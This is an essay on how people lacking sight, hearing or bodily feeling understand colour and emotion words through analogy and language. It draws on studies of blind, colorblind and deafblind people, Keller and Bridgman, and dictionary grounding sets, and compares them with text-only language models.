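An analogy like the blind man's has a source, which the person has experienced, and a target, which she has not. Heat, loudness, mood and smell can serve as sources for color, and Helen Keller used smell. The analogy maps items in the source to items in the target and suggests that the target items relate to one another in ways similar to the source items.

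Suppose a blind woman hears that red is hot, orange is warm, green is cool and blue is cold. This gives her a function *f* from temperatures to colors, with *f*(hot) = red, *f*(cold) = blue, and so on. The function preserves similarity if, whenever temperature *a* is closer to *b* than to *c*, the color *f*(*a*) is more like *f*(*b*) than like *f*(*c*). Cool is closer to cold than to hot, so green should be more like blue than like red. Sighted people agree that it is. She has worked out this fact about color from a fact about temperature, without being told it.

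The condition doesn't always hold. If red is hot, green is cool and blue is cold, then red should be more like green than like blue, because hot is closer to cool than to cold. But on the color circle, green is three steps from red, by way of orange and yellow, and blue is only two, by way of purple. The analogy misleads her because temperature runs along a line, while hues form a circle. Purple fits even less well, since it lies between red and blue and would have to be next to both the hottest and the coldest temperature without being lukewarm.

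Other relations carry over to different degrees:

| Relation | In temperature | In color | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Warm lies between hot and cool | Orange lies between red and green | Yes |
| Opposition | Hot and cold are the two extremes | Red contrasts with blue, but even more with green | Partly |
| Intensity | More heat gives a stronger sensation | A vivid red is stronger than a pale one, but blue can be just as vivid | Partly |
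| Pleasantness | Mild warmth comforts and great heat hurts | Red suggests both love and danger, but looking at it does not hurt | Loosely |

Spence and Di Stefano describe a distinction that helps explain the partial failures. In 1957, the psychologist S. S. Stevens separated sensory scales of how much, such as loudness and heaviness, from scales of what kind, such as hue. Temperature is a scale of how much, and blue is not a smaller amount of red, so it can't capture everything about the difference between the two colors. The philosopher Unwin mentions another feature of hue, that red is unmixed and orange is not. Orange looks like a blend of red and yellow, but warmth does not feel like a blend of two other temperatures.

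Someone who knew only which colors are warm and which are cool would divide them into two groups. Shepard and Cooper's six blind participants did roughly that, although nobody knows whether they were thinking of temperature. A second analogy, between lighter colors and higher notes, would let the blind woman distinguish yellow from red by pitch even though both are warm.

She must also know where the analogy with heat fails. Red paint is no hotter than blue paint, a red apple can be cold, and the blue part of a gas flame is very hot. She can't tell an object's color by feeling its temperature, so the analogy teaches her about red but doesn't enable her to pick out red things.

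The link between red and heat is not purely structural, either. Van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021), in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, point out that sighted people see hot embers glow red. Blind people can pick up the link from patterns of word use, whatever its origin. People rated colors on 17 scales, and the cold-to-hot scale separated the colors most sharply. Sighted people also expect others to share these associations. When 30 American students rated the colors first for themselves and then as they thought other people would, the two sets of ratings correlated at .98.

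### Which matches blind people share

Blind people share some of the matches that sighted people make between color and other senses. In *How the Blind Hear Colour*, Saysani (2019) asked congenitally blind people and people with normal color vision to choose tones to go with color names. Both groups gave higher tones to lighter colors. Sighted participants also gave red a higher tone than green, but blind participants did not distinguish the two. The blind participants seem to have known which colors are light and which are dark, and used pitch to express that. Saysani thinks they relied on what the color words mean, since they had no experience of color to match with the tones.

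Color and weight show a similar pattern. Barilari and colleagues asked 46 early-blind and 46 sighted people in Italy and Belgium whether red or yellow is heavier, and both groups tended to choose red. Their test statistics imply that 42 of the sighted participants and 31 of the blind ones did so, compared with the 23 expected in each group from guessing. When asked whether a boulder is sour or sweet, most people in both groups said sour, and blind participants did so at least as often as sighted ones. So the blind participants agreed less than the sighted ones only when the comparison involved color, and were not generally worse at strange comparisons between senses.

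Mood may be an especially useful source, because blind people feel emotions as directly as anyone else. The best evidence about color and mood comes from colorblind people, who see some colors but confuse others. In *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues (2021) asked 64 red-green colorblind men and 66 men who weren't colorblind to link 12 colors to 20 emotions. The two groups' choices correlated at .82 when the men read color names and .80 when they saw patches of color. The severity of a man's colorblindness made no difference. Jonauskaite and colleagues conclude that adults can make these associations from what they know about colors, without seeing them at the time.

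A case study gives more direct evidence that words can be enough. According to *Exploring touch-colour associations in achromatopsia*, M.S., a person with no color vision, matched textures to color names much as 17 people with normal vision did. When the choices were patches of color, M.S.'s matches no longer resembled theirs. M.S. apparently knew which textures go with the word "red" but could not apply that knowledge to a red patch.

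One of the most widespread matches between hearing and touch seems to be missing or weak in people who have never seen, even though they have both senses. Across many cultures, people pair the made-up word "bouba" with rounded shapes and "kiki" with spiky ones. Sourav, Kekunnaya and colleagues (2019), in *A Protracted Sensitive Period Regulates the Development of Cross-Modal Sound–Shape Associations*, tested this by touch. For each of four pairs of objects, participants reached into a cloth bag, felt a smooth object and a spiky one, and took out the one that matched "bouba" or "kiki".

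Seventy sighted people reliably chose the usual object. So did 12 people who had lost their sight after age 12, including one who had been blind for 39 years. Fifteen congenitally blind people did not do detectably better than chance. With so few people and only four trials each, the experiment could have missed a weak effect, but earlier studies had found similar results.

Sourav and colleagues conclude that the match depends on good vision during childhood. People born with dense cataracts who gained sight through surgery did no better than chance either, even when they could see the shapes. Piller, Senna and Ernst (2023), in *Visual experience shapes the Bouba-Kiki effect and the size-weight illusion*, found instead that the match appears within months of such surgery. But they too found no sign of it in early-blind people.

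Touch and hearing may therefore give a blind person different analogies from those they give a sighted person. Sourav and colleagues cite a study in which early-blind people consistently matched higher notes with smoother or softer textures, while sighted people did not. When a sighted speaker says that yellow is like a high note, a blind listener may also associate yellow with softness, which the speaker did not intend.

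Teachers and designers sometimes try to build such analogies deliberately. Wang and Chuo (2026), in *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation*, interviewed six young people in Taiwan, all blind from birth, about nine colors. For red, the participants handled and smelled an apple and listened to a fire engine's siren. Their descriptions included "sweet", "passionate" and "emergency". For white, the stimuli were a marshmallow and a rooster's crow, and participants called the color "soft", "dawn" and "noisy". These answers show that blind people can describe colors in rich sensory terms. But "noisy" surely describes the rooster, so the answers are little evidence of whether the participants perceived any likeness between a sound and a color.

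### Rating a sense one does not have

Psychologists often ask people to rate how strongly a word's meaning involves each sense, and call the average ratings sensory norms. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, by Laura Speed and colleagues (2025), tests whether blind people's ratings differ from sighted people's. If the ratings reflect what raters have experienced, blind people should give low ratings for vision.

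Speed and colleagues recruited 17 early-blind Dutch speakers and 17 sighted speakers of similar age, gender and education. On average, the blind participants had lost their sight at about eight months old. Six could tell light from dark, but none could see colors or shapes. Everyone listened to 100 nouns, 20 each naming animals, musical instruments, things with a distinctive feel, foods and things with a distinctive smell. For each noun, they rated from 0 to 5 how much people experience the thing by sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body.

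The ratings for vision did not differ significantly between blind participants, who averaged 4.09, and sighted participants, who averaged 4.36. Blind participants gave clearly higher ratings for touch, 3.35 against 2.74, in every category except animals. Speed and colleagues suggest that touch makes up for some of what blind people miss by not seeing. Animals may be an exception because few people handle an alligator or a stork, and only two of the 20 animals were common pets.

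The two groups' average ratings were similar, but they disagreed about particular words. Across the 100 nouns, the correlation between blind and sighted people's ratings was .93 for touch and .94 for smell, but only .55 for vision. Blind participants thought perfume was much less visual than sighted participants did, perhaps because they did not know how much effort goes into the bottles. They thought satin was more visual, perhaps overestimating slightly because satin is very smooth and things that people can feel are often things they can see. With 17 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small difference in the averages.

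The wording of the question matters here. Speed and colleagues asked how "people" experience each thing because they assumed that blind participants would otherwise give every noun a 0 for vision. They contrast their result with a study that asked participants what they themselves could experience, in which deaf people rated words lower for sound than hearing people did.

Raters can thus come close to the norms for a sense they lack. The blind participants knew, without having to see a butterfly, that people experience butterflies mainly by sight. If a language model gives "butterfly" a high rating for vision, the rating likewise shows knowledge of how people experience butterflies, but it is not evidence that the model has any experience of its own.

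### Does color have a counterpart in touch or hearing?

Some researchers think analogy helps very little in understanding color. Hauptman and colleagues accept that blind people can learn about other aspects of vision through touch and hearing. A blind person can feel that a ball is round, for example, and roundness is the same property whether she feels it or sees it. But Hauptman and colleagues write that color has "no auditory or tactile analogs", and infer that language must be an important source of what blind people know about it.

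Brain research offers some evidence that blind people don't understand red mainly through felt heat. BPS Research Digest's *How do blind people who've never seen colour, think about colour?* (2019) quotes the neuroscientist Alfonso Caramazza on a study that found blind people's knowledge of color in a brain region that usually deals with words for things nobody can sense, such as "justice" and "virtue". If they did understand red mainly through heat, one might have expected areas involved in touch to play a larger part. Still, the location of this knowledge doesn't show how a person acquired it or what she can connect it to.

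Spence and Di Stefano's review also counts against a deep likeness between color and sound. Pitch and hue can both be arranged in a circle, since notes start again at each octave and purple leads back to red. Isaac Newton compared the colors of the spectrum with the notes of a scale. But when people line up the two circles, the paired notes and colors do not seem alike. Tastes have no natural order, yet people reliably pair them with particular colors. So a shared structure is not enough to make two sensations seem alike, and people can match sensations without one.

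They think emotion is the simplest explanation for the affinity most people feel between color and music. A fast, cheerful tune and a bright yellow go together because both seem happy. Other psychologists, including Lawrence Marks, have argued that some likenesses, such as the one between high notes and bright colors, are part of perception itself. *Synesthesia, at and near its borders* notes that even infants match some sights and sounds this way, which makes it unlikely that all these matches come from language.

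Hauptman and colleagues are right that a blind person could not discover by touch that red is hot. Someone has to tell her, or she has to pick it up from the way people talk. But touch could still contribute afterward. She can learn from language which temperature goes with which color, and from her own experience what the temperatures are like and how they relate. None of these experiments separates the two contributions. A blind person who says that red is hot might be thinking of heat she has felt or just repeating a familiar phrase.

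### The analogy without either experience

A text-only model has words for temperatures and colors but no experience of either. It can still carry over relations from one to the other, because preserving similarity depends only on which temperatures are close to one another and which colors are. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* reports that models can recover a good deal of such information from text. A model can therefore infer that green is more like blue than like red, just as the blind woman did.

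People may make some matches between the senses just by comparing positions on separate scales. In the 1930s, Erich von Hornbostel had people match tones and smells to shades of gray, and he concluded that all the senses share a quality of brightness. A critic named Cohen replied that people might simply be matching a tone near the top of its range with a gray near the top of its own. Spence and Di Stefano largely side with Cohen. If Cohen is right, a system that knew the order of items on each scale could make the same matches without feeling anything. But if people link scarlet and the trumpet because both stir them, a blind person can feel what links the two by hearing a trumpet, whereas a model has only descriptions of the feeling.

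The blind woman can also go back to the feeling of heat. She can hold her hand near a stove, notice that heat spreads, lingers and reaches her from a distance, and then ask whether red does anything similar. A text-only model connects "hot" only to other words, so it can use only the details that someone has written down. People have written a great deal about heat, so this limit may seldom affect its answers.

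Nadler, Guilbeault and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical or Embodied?*, compared a language model with people on this kind of task. Stanford University's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?* (2025) describes the design. The researchers recruited more than 500 men with normal color vision, more than 150 colorblind men and a group of painters. They also asked GPT-3.5, a model behind early versions of ChatGPT, every question more than 100 times. Participants chose which of 12 colors fitted a word best and which fitted it least. A few of the words, such as "blood", have an obvious color, but most do not, including "shame", "sociology", the numbers one to five and invented words such as "smeex".

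For a typical word, between 20 and 40 percent of the men in each group chose the same color, compared with about 8 percent by chance. Colorblind men mostly made the same choices as other men. GPT-3.5 was also consistent, but its choices often differed from theirs. It paired "math" with blue, as people did, but for the invented word "gricker" it overwhelmingly chose green, while people most often chose gray. Both color names start with "gr", as "gricker" does, so spelling may have influenced both answers.

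GPT-3.5 did worse when it had to reverse an association. People most often chose pink as the opposite of "math", while the model chose purple. This question has no correct answer, but Nadler and colleagues also report that the model's reversals were often inconsistent with its earlier choices. A good analogy should preserve opposition, so this inconsistency is a more revealing failure than an unusual color for "gricker".

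The researchers also asked people and the model to explain metaphors. McNulty (2025), in *Can ChatGPT actually “see” red?*, reports that the model did fairly well with "it was a very pink party", explaining that pink suggests happiness, love and kindness, but had more trouble with "the meeting made him burgundy". People referred to bodily or visual experience more often than the model did, and painters were the best at interpreting unfamiliar metaphors. Nadler and colleagues take the painters' success as a sign that working with color deepens a person's understanding of color words. But painters presumably also read and talk about color more than other people do, so their advantage could come partly from language.

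McNulty and Guilbeault interpret the similarity between colorblind and other men differently. McNulty presents it as evidence that people may not need to see colors to understand color metaphors. In an interview with AIhub, *Statistical or embodied?* (2026), Guilbeault argues that if colorblind people learned these associations only from word statistics, their answers should have been closer to the model's. Guilbeault thinks their answers were not closer because colorblind people have emotions, hear sounds and see at least shades of gray, and can use all of this to make sense of color.

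The argument relies on the doubtful assumption that GPT-3.5 shows what a model can learn from word statistics. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and is now several generations old. Its successor, GPT-4, matched people's color–concept ratings well, though perhaps with help from images. Guilbeault doubts that more text alone would fix the problem, but one early model's failure is weak evidence for that view.

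It is also unclear how far the result extends to people who have never seen, since all the colorblind participants had some vision. Guilbeault cites the pairing of "kiki" with spiky shapes as an example of the bodily intuition that colorblind people can use, but Sourav and colleagues did not find that pairing in congenitally blind people. Without that intuition, blind people's color associations might be closer to the model's than the colorblind men's were. Or they might stay close to sighted people's, because blind people know from experience what shame, heat and a loud trumpet are like.

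## People who lack several senses or much bodily feeling

A blind person who hears that red is hot has felt heat, so her other senses may contribute to her understanding of "red." Studying people with fewer senses could help show how much. If their words lose meaning with each missing sense, a text-only model, which has no senses, is less likely to be able to ground its words as blind people ground color words. It is more likely to be able to if these people's words keep their meaning as long as they can still receive language.

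### How Bridgman and Keller learned their first words

Laura Bridgman, born in New Hampshire in 1829, and Helen Keller, born in Alabama in 1880, both became deaf and blind through illness. Keller fell ill at nineteen months and kept her senses of touch, taste and smell. Bridgman fell ill at two, when she had begun to talk. According to the Perkins School for the Blind, where she later lived, she also lost most of her senses of smell and taste. That left her with little except touch, movement and the feelings inside her body.

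At home, Bridgman used a few gestures. A pat on the head meant approval, a pat on the back meant disapproval, a pull meant "come" and a push meant "go". Samuel Gridley Howe, the school's director, began teaching her English words in 1837, when she was seven. Charles Dickens, in *American Notes for General Circulation* (1842), quotes Howe's account of the method:

1. Howe pasted labels in raised letters onto spoons, keys and other common objects, and Bridgman felt both the labels and the objects.
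2. He gave her loose copies of the labels, and she learned to lay the label "key" on the key.
3. He gave her separate letters, and she learned to arrange them into the right word.
4. She then learned to spell words with her fingers, and to read them by feeling another person's hand.

At first Howe thought she was only imitating him, like a clever dog learning tricks. After some weeks she seemed to realize that she could make a sign for something in her own mind and show it to someone else. Keller's education began in a similar way. Her teacher, Annie Sullivan, spelled words into her hand. *Helen Keller*, a paper on Keller's reputation, describes this as a game that at first meant nothing to her. That changed when Sullivan spelled "water" into one hand while water from a pump ran over the other.

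If these accounts are right, both girls could produce correct signs before they understood what signs were for, so correct use alone did not prove understanding. But Howe judged the change partly by the look on Bridgman's face, and he had a school to promote. The New Republic's *The Marble Cell* (2001), a review of three biographies, notes that one biographer found places where Howe had embellished his account of her progress.

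In Bridgman's later lessons, touch affected even words she learned from definitions. Howe reports in *Laura Bridgman* that a teacher explained "widow" to her as a woman whose husband is dead. When Bridgman restated the definition, she said that the man was "dead, and cold", and sank down with a gesture for burial. The teacher had mentioned neither coldness nor burial, but Bridgman had once touched a dead body. Her experience could also mislead her. She knew a bachelor who smoked, so she defined a bachelor as a man who has no wife and smokes a pipe.

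A text-only model could also have added coldness to the definition of "widow", but only from what people have written.

### Understanding color through smell

Keller could use smell as well as touch. In *The World I Live In* (1908), she explained that she understood how scarlet could differ from crimson because an orange smells different from a grapefruit. She got the idea of a shade from roses, because several varieties near her all smelled unmistakably of rose, yet she could tell them apart.

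Smell also helped Keller understand what kind of sense sight is. Touch reaches only what is in contact with the body, but she could smell a tree from some way off, so she could understand that other people saw one without touching it. She also knew that she was red when her cheeks felt hot.

Most of what she wrote about particular colors seems to have come from language. She called white pure and green exuberant, and associated red with love, shame and strength. She said she had talked and read so much about colors that she attached meanings to them without trying, as everyone does with words such as "hope" and "monotheism". A text-only model could pick up these associations in much the same way.

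Keller also imagined losing her remaining senses of taste, smell and touch. She wrote that she would then have to take her "conception of the universe wholly from others", and that the objects she loved would become "formless, dead things". This nearly describes a text-only model's position, but Keller was imagining the loss of senses she had used all her life. After a few days without smell, she also concluded that the absence of a sense need not dull the mind.

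### The charge of "hearsay knowledge"

Some of Keller's critics thought she was already in that position. When her first book appeared in 1903, a reviewer in *The Nation* wrote that all her knowledge was "hearsay knowledge". In 1929, another reviewer objected that she had never seen the moon and did not know what pink is. According to Koffler Arts' *sometimes faking it is vital*, the blind psychologist Thomas Cutsforth complained in 1933 that her visual language implied "a birthright sold for a mess of verbiage".

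An incident from Keller's childhood gave the critics some support. At eleven, she wrote a story that repeated parts of a published one nearly word for word. Someone had probably read the published story to her three years earlier, but she did not remember it. The New Republic treats the question of plagiarism as unresolved. Whatever she intended, the episode shows that she could take a vivid description from someone else's words without noticing.

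Keller said that her remaining senses contained likenesses to the missing ones, and that she worked out visual words from these likenesses. Bresnahan (2021), in *An Inexhaustible Ocean of Likenesses*, defends her use of metaphor on quite different grounds, arguing that her critics misunderstood how language relates to the material world.

The other answer is that much of a word's meaning comes from other words, for both sighted and blind people. Dokecki (1966), in *Verbalism and the Blind*, used this argument against the view that blind people's words are meaningless without a sensory basis. DeMott, in *Verbalism and Affective Meaning for Blind*, found that blind and sighted participants gave words similar emotional meanings, even words for things that are hard to identify by touch. DeMott concluded that associations between words best explain how blind people acquire meaning.

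For a text-only model, it matters which defense is right. Dokecki's applies to the model as much as to Keller, because the model has plenty of associations between words. Keller's own defense does not apply to the model, because it depends on smells, textures and warmth. DeMott's result does not show which defense is right, since blind people could agree with sighted people about a word's emotional meaning through shared feelings, shared word associations or both.

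The 1929 reviewer had a point about pink, since Keller could not remember how it looks, but the same complaint does not apply to her emotion words. Keller wrote that she learned the outward signs of feeling by touch, including how people start in fear or tense up when suppressing pain, and compared them with her own experiences. Bridgman also had feelings to connect with emotion words. After learning English, she recalled being afraid when she touched a dead man as a small child. If the memory is accurate, she felt fear when she had no word for it.

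Keller remembered the order differently. She said that thought, which came with language, first made her conscious of love, joy and the other emotions. But she warned that people's memories of early childhood are unreliable. On either account, she and Bridgman had emotions to attach the words to, so neither learned "fear" from language alone.

### People deafblind from birth

Both women had seen, heard and begun to learn language before their illnesses. The New Republic's reviewer doubts that either would have succeeded if she had been born deafblind. *Language and communication development in preschool children with visual impairment*, a review of earlier research, seems at first to support this. It reports that people who are deafblind from birth often remain at a preverbal stage.

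The language difficulties of congenitally deafblind people may not mean that language needs sight or hearing to develop. Costain and Rose (2026), in *Bodily-sensory modalities are linguistic modalities*, count people as congenitally deafblind if a severe loss of both senses in the first year keeps them from starting to learn a language. Difficulty with language is therefore part of the definition. Most people in the group have some sight or hearing, and most also have other disabilities, which can affect movement, touch or how the brain processes sensory information.

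Lack of opportunity is another explanation. Costain and Rose say that most people with congenital deafblindness have had far too little support, and that few people around them sign consistently by touch. The children also have few chances to explore objects on their own. If the missing senses were the main obstacle, one would expect people with less sight and hearing to have greater delays in thinking or communication. The few available surveys have not found this pattern, but they could easily have missed it because no standard test exists for these children.

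Researchers know little about what such children could achieve in better conditions. In *Cognitive potential of children and adolescents with CHARGE syndrome and deafblindness*, Skei, Skei and colleagues (2024) note that people in the field assumed that deafblind people have the same cognitive potential as others, but had no data to support this. They tested the assumption with 15 young people, first under standard conditions and then with adjustments for their sensory and motor impairments.

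Touch can carry a full language. *From Contact to Conversation* describes protactile, a language that emerged among DeafBlind people in Seattle in 2007. Its first users already knew other languages, so they do not show that someone can learn a first language by touch. But in a case study by Costain and Rose, an adult used protactile methods with a child who was deafblind from birth. They explored an object together with their hands, and the adult named it only after both had touched it.

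Research on toddlers suggests that lacking a sense makes particular words harder to learn, while late access to language holds back the whole vocabulary. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 congenitally blind children with 72 sighted children who had equally large vocabularies. The blind children were less likely to say highly visual words such as "blue" and "see". Deaf children who got access to language late were less likely to produce words in general.

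Children who are deafblind from birth usually have limited access to language as well as to sight and hearing, whereas a text-only model has no senses but receives more language than any person. The children's difficulties are therefore poor evidence about what a learner can get from language when it is available.

### Losing touch, body position and bodily feedback

Other people keep sight and hearing but lose much of the feeling in their bodies. Ian Waterman, a British butcher, fell ill in 1971, at nineteen, and lost touch and the sense of body position from the neck down. He could still feel pain and temperature, and his muscles worked, but he couldn't tell where his limbs were without looking. He taught himself to sit, stand and walk again by watching his body. His speech remained fluent, and he could still talk about touch and movement.

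The loss may have had a subtler effect on how he understood other people's actions. In 2005, Simone Bosbach, Jonathan Cole and colleagues showed Waterman and another person with a similar condition videos of people lifting boxes. Both could judge how heavy the boxes were, but they had trouble telling whether the lifter had expected a different weight, which other viewers could detect from the movement. This evidence is suggestive at best because it comes from only two people with such a condition, and it concerns how they understood actions more than words.

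Spinal cord injuries are more relevant to emotion, because they block much of the feedback from the body. In 1966, the psychologist George Hohmann, who had such an injury himself, reported interviews with 25 injured men. They generally described weaker anger and fear than before, especially if their injuries were high on the spine, which cut off feeling from more of the body. One man said he now felt "a mental kind of anger", without the heat it used to have.

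Later findings mostly contradict Hohmann's. In 1988, Kathleen Chwalisz, Ed Diener and Dennis Gallagher found that people with spinal cord injuries still reported intense emotions, including fear. In 2002, Pilar Cobos and colleagues showed emotional pictures to 19 people with spinal cord injuries and 19 without, and found no general weakening of felt emotion in the injured group. Both studies had comparison groups, while Hohmann's study relied on men's memories of how they had felt years earlier.

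Even so, the newer results do not show that people can have emotions without bodily feeling. A spinal cord injury leaves feeling in the face and head, and the vagus nerve, which carries signals from the heart and gut to the brain, bypasses the spinal cord.

Pure autonomic failure, a rare disease that usually begins in middle age or later, damages the nerves that regulate heart rate, blood pressure and sweating, so a frightening event no longer produces the usual bodily changes. Hugo Critchley and colleagues have found at most a slight blunting of emotion in people with the disease. In 2004, he and others reported that patients could still recognize other people's emotions.

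These studies mainly examined feelings and the recognition of emotion, not the meanings of emotion words. The man who described a "mental" anger evidently still knew what "anger" meant, since he could say how his own had changed. But he could remember how anger used to feel, so his case does not show that someone could learn the word without ever having had the feeling.

### What happens when a spoke is missing

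The hub-and-spoke account of word meaning, which Matthew Lambon Ralph and colleagues set out in 2017, gives one explanation of why a concept can survive the loss of a sense. On this account, separate brain areas, called spokes, process what things look like, how they sound, what people say about them, how people handle them, what they are for, and whether they are pleasant or unpleasant. A hub in the anterior temporal lobes, toward the front of the brain on each side, combines this information into a single concept.

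The main evidence comes from semantic dementia, a disease that damages the hub area. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* explains that patients lose knowledge across every modality, so they might fail to recognize a dog from its name, picture or bark. Damage to a single spoke, by contrast, should mainly affect one kind of information.

A simplified formula makes the effects of missing spokes easier to see. Suppose a person's concept is *h* = *f*(*v*, *t*, *s*, *b*, *l*), where *v* is information from vision, *t* from touch, *s* from the other external senses, *b* from the body and *l* from language, and *f* is whatever the hub does to combine them. Lambon Ralph and colleagues developed the hub-and-spoke account largely to explain damaged adult brains, so applying it to spokes that never worked is an extrapolation.

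For someone born blind, *v* is empty. She can still build a rich concept of a lemon from its waxy skin, sour taste and smell, and she can learn from language that it is yellow. The lack of vision should affect her concept of red more, because only vision detects color directly.

Brain research fits this picture reasonably well. Campbell and colleagues report that in blind adults, the brain responds differently to "rainbow", which they cannot perceive, than to "rain", which they can feel and hear, or to an abstract word such as "freedom". Blind adults seem to treat a rainbow as a thing in the world, even though they have learned about it from other people. This may be because language connects "rainbow" to rain and the sky, which they know from experience.

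A text-only model has only *l*, the language input, and without it the hub would have nothing to combine. With this one input, the hub could still find patterns in language, such as the similarity between lemons and limes, but it could not connect the word "lemon" with the fruit's taste or the feel of its skin. In the original account, concepts are made from verbal and nonverbal experience together, and a text-only model has only the verbal part.

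Researchers now dispute whether the brain has a single hub. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* describes a 2025 study of 33 patients with semantic dementia, by Cui and colleagues. It found that the left anterior temporal lobe supported abstract verbal meaning, while the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, contributed to both verbal and nonverbal meaning. If several areas handle meaning, a system with only language might reproduce some of their functions better than others. But the study does not show that a language model contains anything like either area.

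### No known human without any senses

None of these people comes close to lacking every sense, and those with the greatest bodily losses had already learned to speak:

| Case | What is missing | What remains | When the loss came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Keller | Sight and hearing | Touch, smell, taste, bodily feeling | 19 months |
| Laura Bridgman | Sight, hearing, most smell and taste | Touch, bodily feeling | Two years |
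| People deafblind from birth | Much or all of sight and hearing | Usually touch and bodily feeling, often some sight or hearing | Birth or first year |
| Ian Waterman | Touch and body position below the neck | Sight, hearing, smell, taste, pain, temperature | 19 years |
| People with spinal cord injury | Much feeling below the injury | Sight, hearing, smell, taste, feeling above the injury | Often adulthood |
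| People with pure autonomic failure | Many automatic bodily reactions | The external senses | Usually middle age or later |
| Text-only model | Every sense | Text | Never had any |

When someone loses a sense after learning language, their case is weak evidence about whether they could have learned the words without it. Chalmers allows for this by defining the view that thought requires sensing as a claim about *having had* senses. On that view, a person who loses a sense could keep having the thoughts it made possible, so Waterman's fluency is no evidence against the view.

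Chalmers knows of no human who has lacked all senses, including the bodily ones, from birth. He thinks such a person would very likely never develop the ability to think, at least given normal human biology and present medicine. A text-only model would not face the same obstacles, so this conclusion may not apply to it.

A baby without any senses could not receive language. Bridgman could neither see nor hear, but she could feel raised letters, whereas a teacher would have no such way to reach this baby. The baby also could not notice a parent's touch or discover that its movements had effects, and its brain would miss the stimulation that normal development needs. A text-only model receives language directly as data, so it can develop its abilities without a parent, a teacher or a growing brain. If the baby never learned to think, the lack of language might be as much a cause as the lack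 of senses.

Chalmers separates the claim that humans need senses to think from the claim that every possible thinker does. Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas accepted the first claim but rejected the second, because they believed that angels and God could think without senses. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a man who comes into existence fully formed, floating in the air and feeling nothing, and argued that he would still know that he existed. The man has senses but is not using them, so he is not quite a thinker without senses. But he is an adult from the start, so the question of how a baby in his condition would learn to think does not arise.

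Chalmers argues that a system without senses could at least think about arithmetic, for example by judging that one plus one is two. He accepts that the concept of red can consist partly of a sensory representation, but finds this much less plausible for the concept of two. A system could therefore think and still lack part of what a sighted person means by "red", or part of what anyone who has been frightened means by "fear".

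## How many words must be learned from experience before the rest can be defined

Laura Bridgman learned "key" by handling a key, and "widow" from an explanation in words she already knew. Nobody could learn every word from explanations, because the words in the explanations have to be learned too. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014) works out how few words a person would have to learn from experience before definitions could supply the rest. Harnad, a coauthor, later used this work to argue that a text-only model, unlike a blind or deafblind speaker, has no grounded words.

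### The smallest vocabulary that defines the rest

Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues treated a dictionary as a directed graph, in which each point is a word and an arrow runs from each word in a definition to the word it helps define. If the entry for "zebra" is "striped horse", arrows run from "striped" and "horse" to "zebra". The graph includes only content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), not words such as "of" and "if".

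Let *U* be the set of words someone already knows. A word is definable from *U* if every content word in its definition either belongs to *U* or is definable from *U*. If every other word in the dictionary is definable from *U*, then *U* is a grounding set. Someone who knew only the words in a grounding set could learn the rest of the dictionary by looking up words in the right order.

A grounding set must contain at least one word from every circle of definitions. Suppose a dictionary explains "big" as "large" and "large" as "big". A reader who knows neither word cannot learn either from these entries, and the same is true of longer circles.

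One word from each circle is also enough. Suppose the reader looks up an unknown word, then an unknown word in its definition, and so on. Every circle contains a known word, so this search can never return to a word it has already passed. The dictionary is finite, so the search must end at a word whose definition contains only known words. The reader can learn that word, add it to *U*, and repeat the search until no unknown words remain.

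The grounding sets turned out to be small:

| Dictionary | Words analyzed | Smallest grounding set found | Share of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 373 | 1.5% |
| Longman | 31,026 | 452 | 1.5% |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 1,396 | 1.5% |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 1,094 | 1.3% |

The numbers are approximate. Finding the smallest set is so hard that, for the two larger dictionaries, several days of computing gave only a near-optimal answer. The researchers also kept only the first meaning of each word, so a reader who wanted all the meanings would probably need to start with more words.

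Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues claim that learning a language can't begin with definitions. They expect people to go on combining experience with explanation all their lives, and don't think anyone learns a language by memorizing 373 words from experience and looking up the rest.

Every dictionary has a huge number of smallest grounding sets, because a reader can often break a circle of definitions at any of several words. People learn the words in the most tightly interlinked part of each dictionary earlier than other words and use them more often, but these words are about as abstract as the rest of the dictionary. In *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions*, Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025) analyzed eight dictionaries with a method that also represents how the words in a definition relate to one another, and found that the remaining words became more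 abstract as they removed dispensable ones. This is a little surprising if definitions depend on things people can see and touch, but a learner can still break a circle at its most concrete word.

### A dictionary of eight words

A very small dictionary shows what happens when someone loses a sense. Only words with their own entries count, so the example ignores words such as "part" and "turn".

| Word | Definition | Words needed |
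|---|---|---|
| eye | the part people see with | see |
| see | to use the eyes | eye |
| color | a quality people can only see | see |
| eat | to swallow food | food |
| food | what people eat | eat |
| tomato | a red food | red, food |
| red | the color of a tomato | color, tomato |
| blush | to turn red | red |

The three circles are "eye" and "see", "eat" and "food", and "tomato" and "red". A smallest grounding set contains one word from each circle, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such sets.

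A sighted child might learn six of the words from experience: "eye", "see", "color", "eat", "tomato" and "red". Now take away "see", "color" and "red", which a child born blind can't learn this way. She can still touch an eye, eat, and hold a tomato, and these three words are enough to reach the others:

1. From "eye" she can learn "see", and from "eat" she can learn "food".
2. From "see" she can learn "color".
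3. From "color" and "tomato" she can learn "red".
4. From "red" she can learn "blush".

She ends up with all eight words, including a correct description of red as the color of a tomato, but the description doesn't show her how red looks. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues make an exception for new sensations, saying that a person has to see ochre, or smell something acetic, to know what the word refers to. So the graph overstates what a definition of "red" can give a blind child, but the lack of color experience doesn't affect "food" or "eye".

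If she had never come across a tomato, she would know only "eye" and "eat" from experience and could reach five words. With "eat" alone she could reach two. With no words from experience she could reach none, because every definition contains at least one word and she would not know any of them. This would be true whether the dictionary had eight entries or 91,388.

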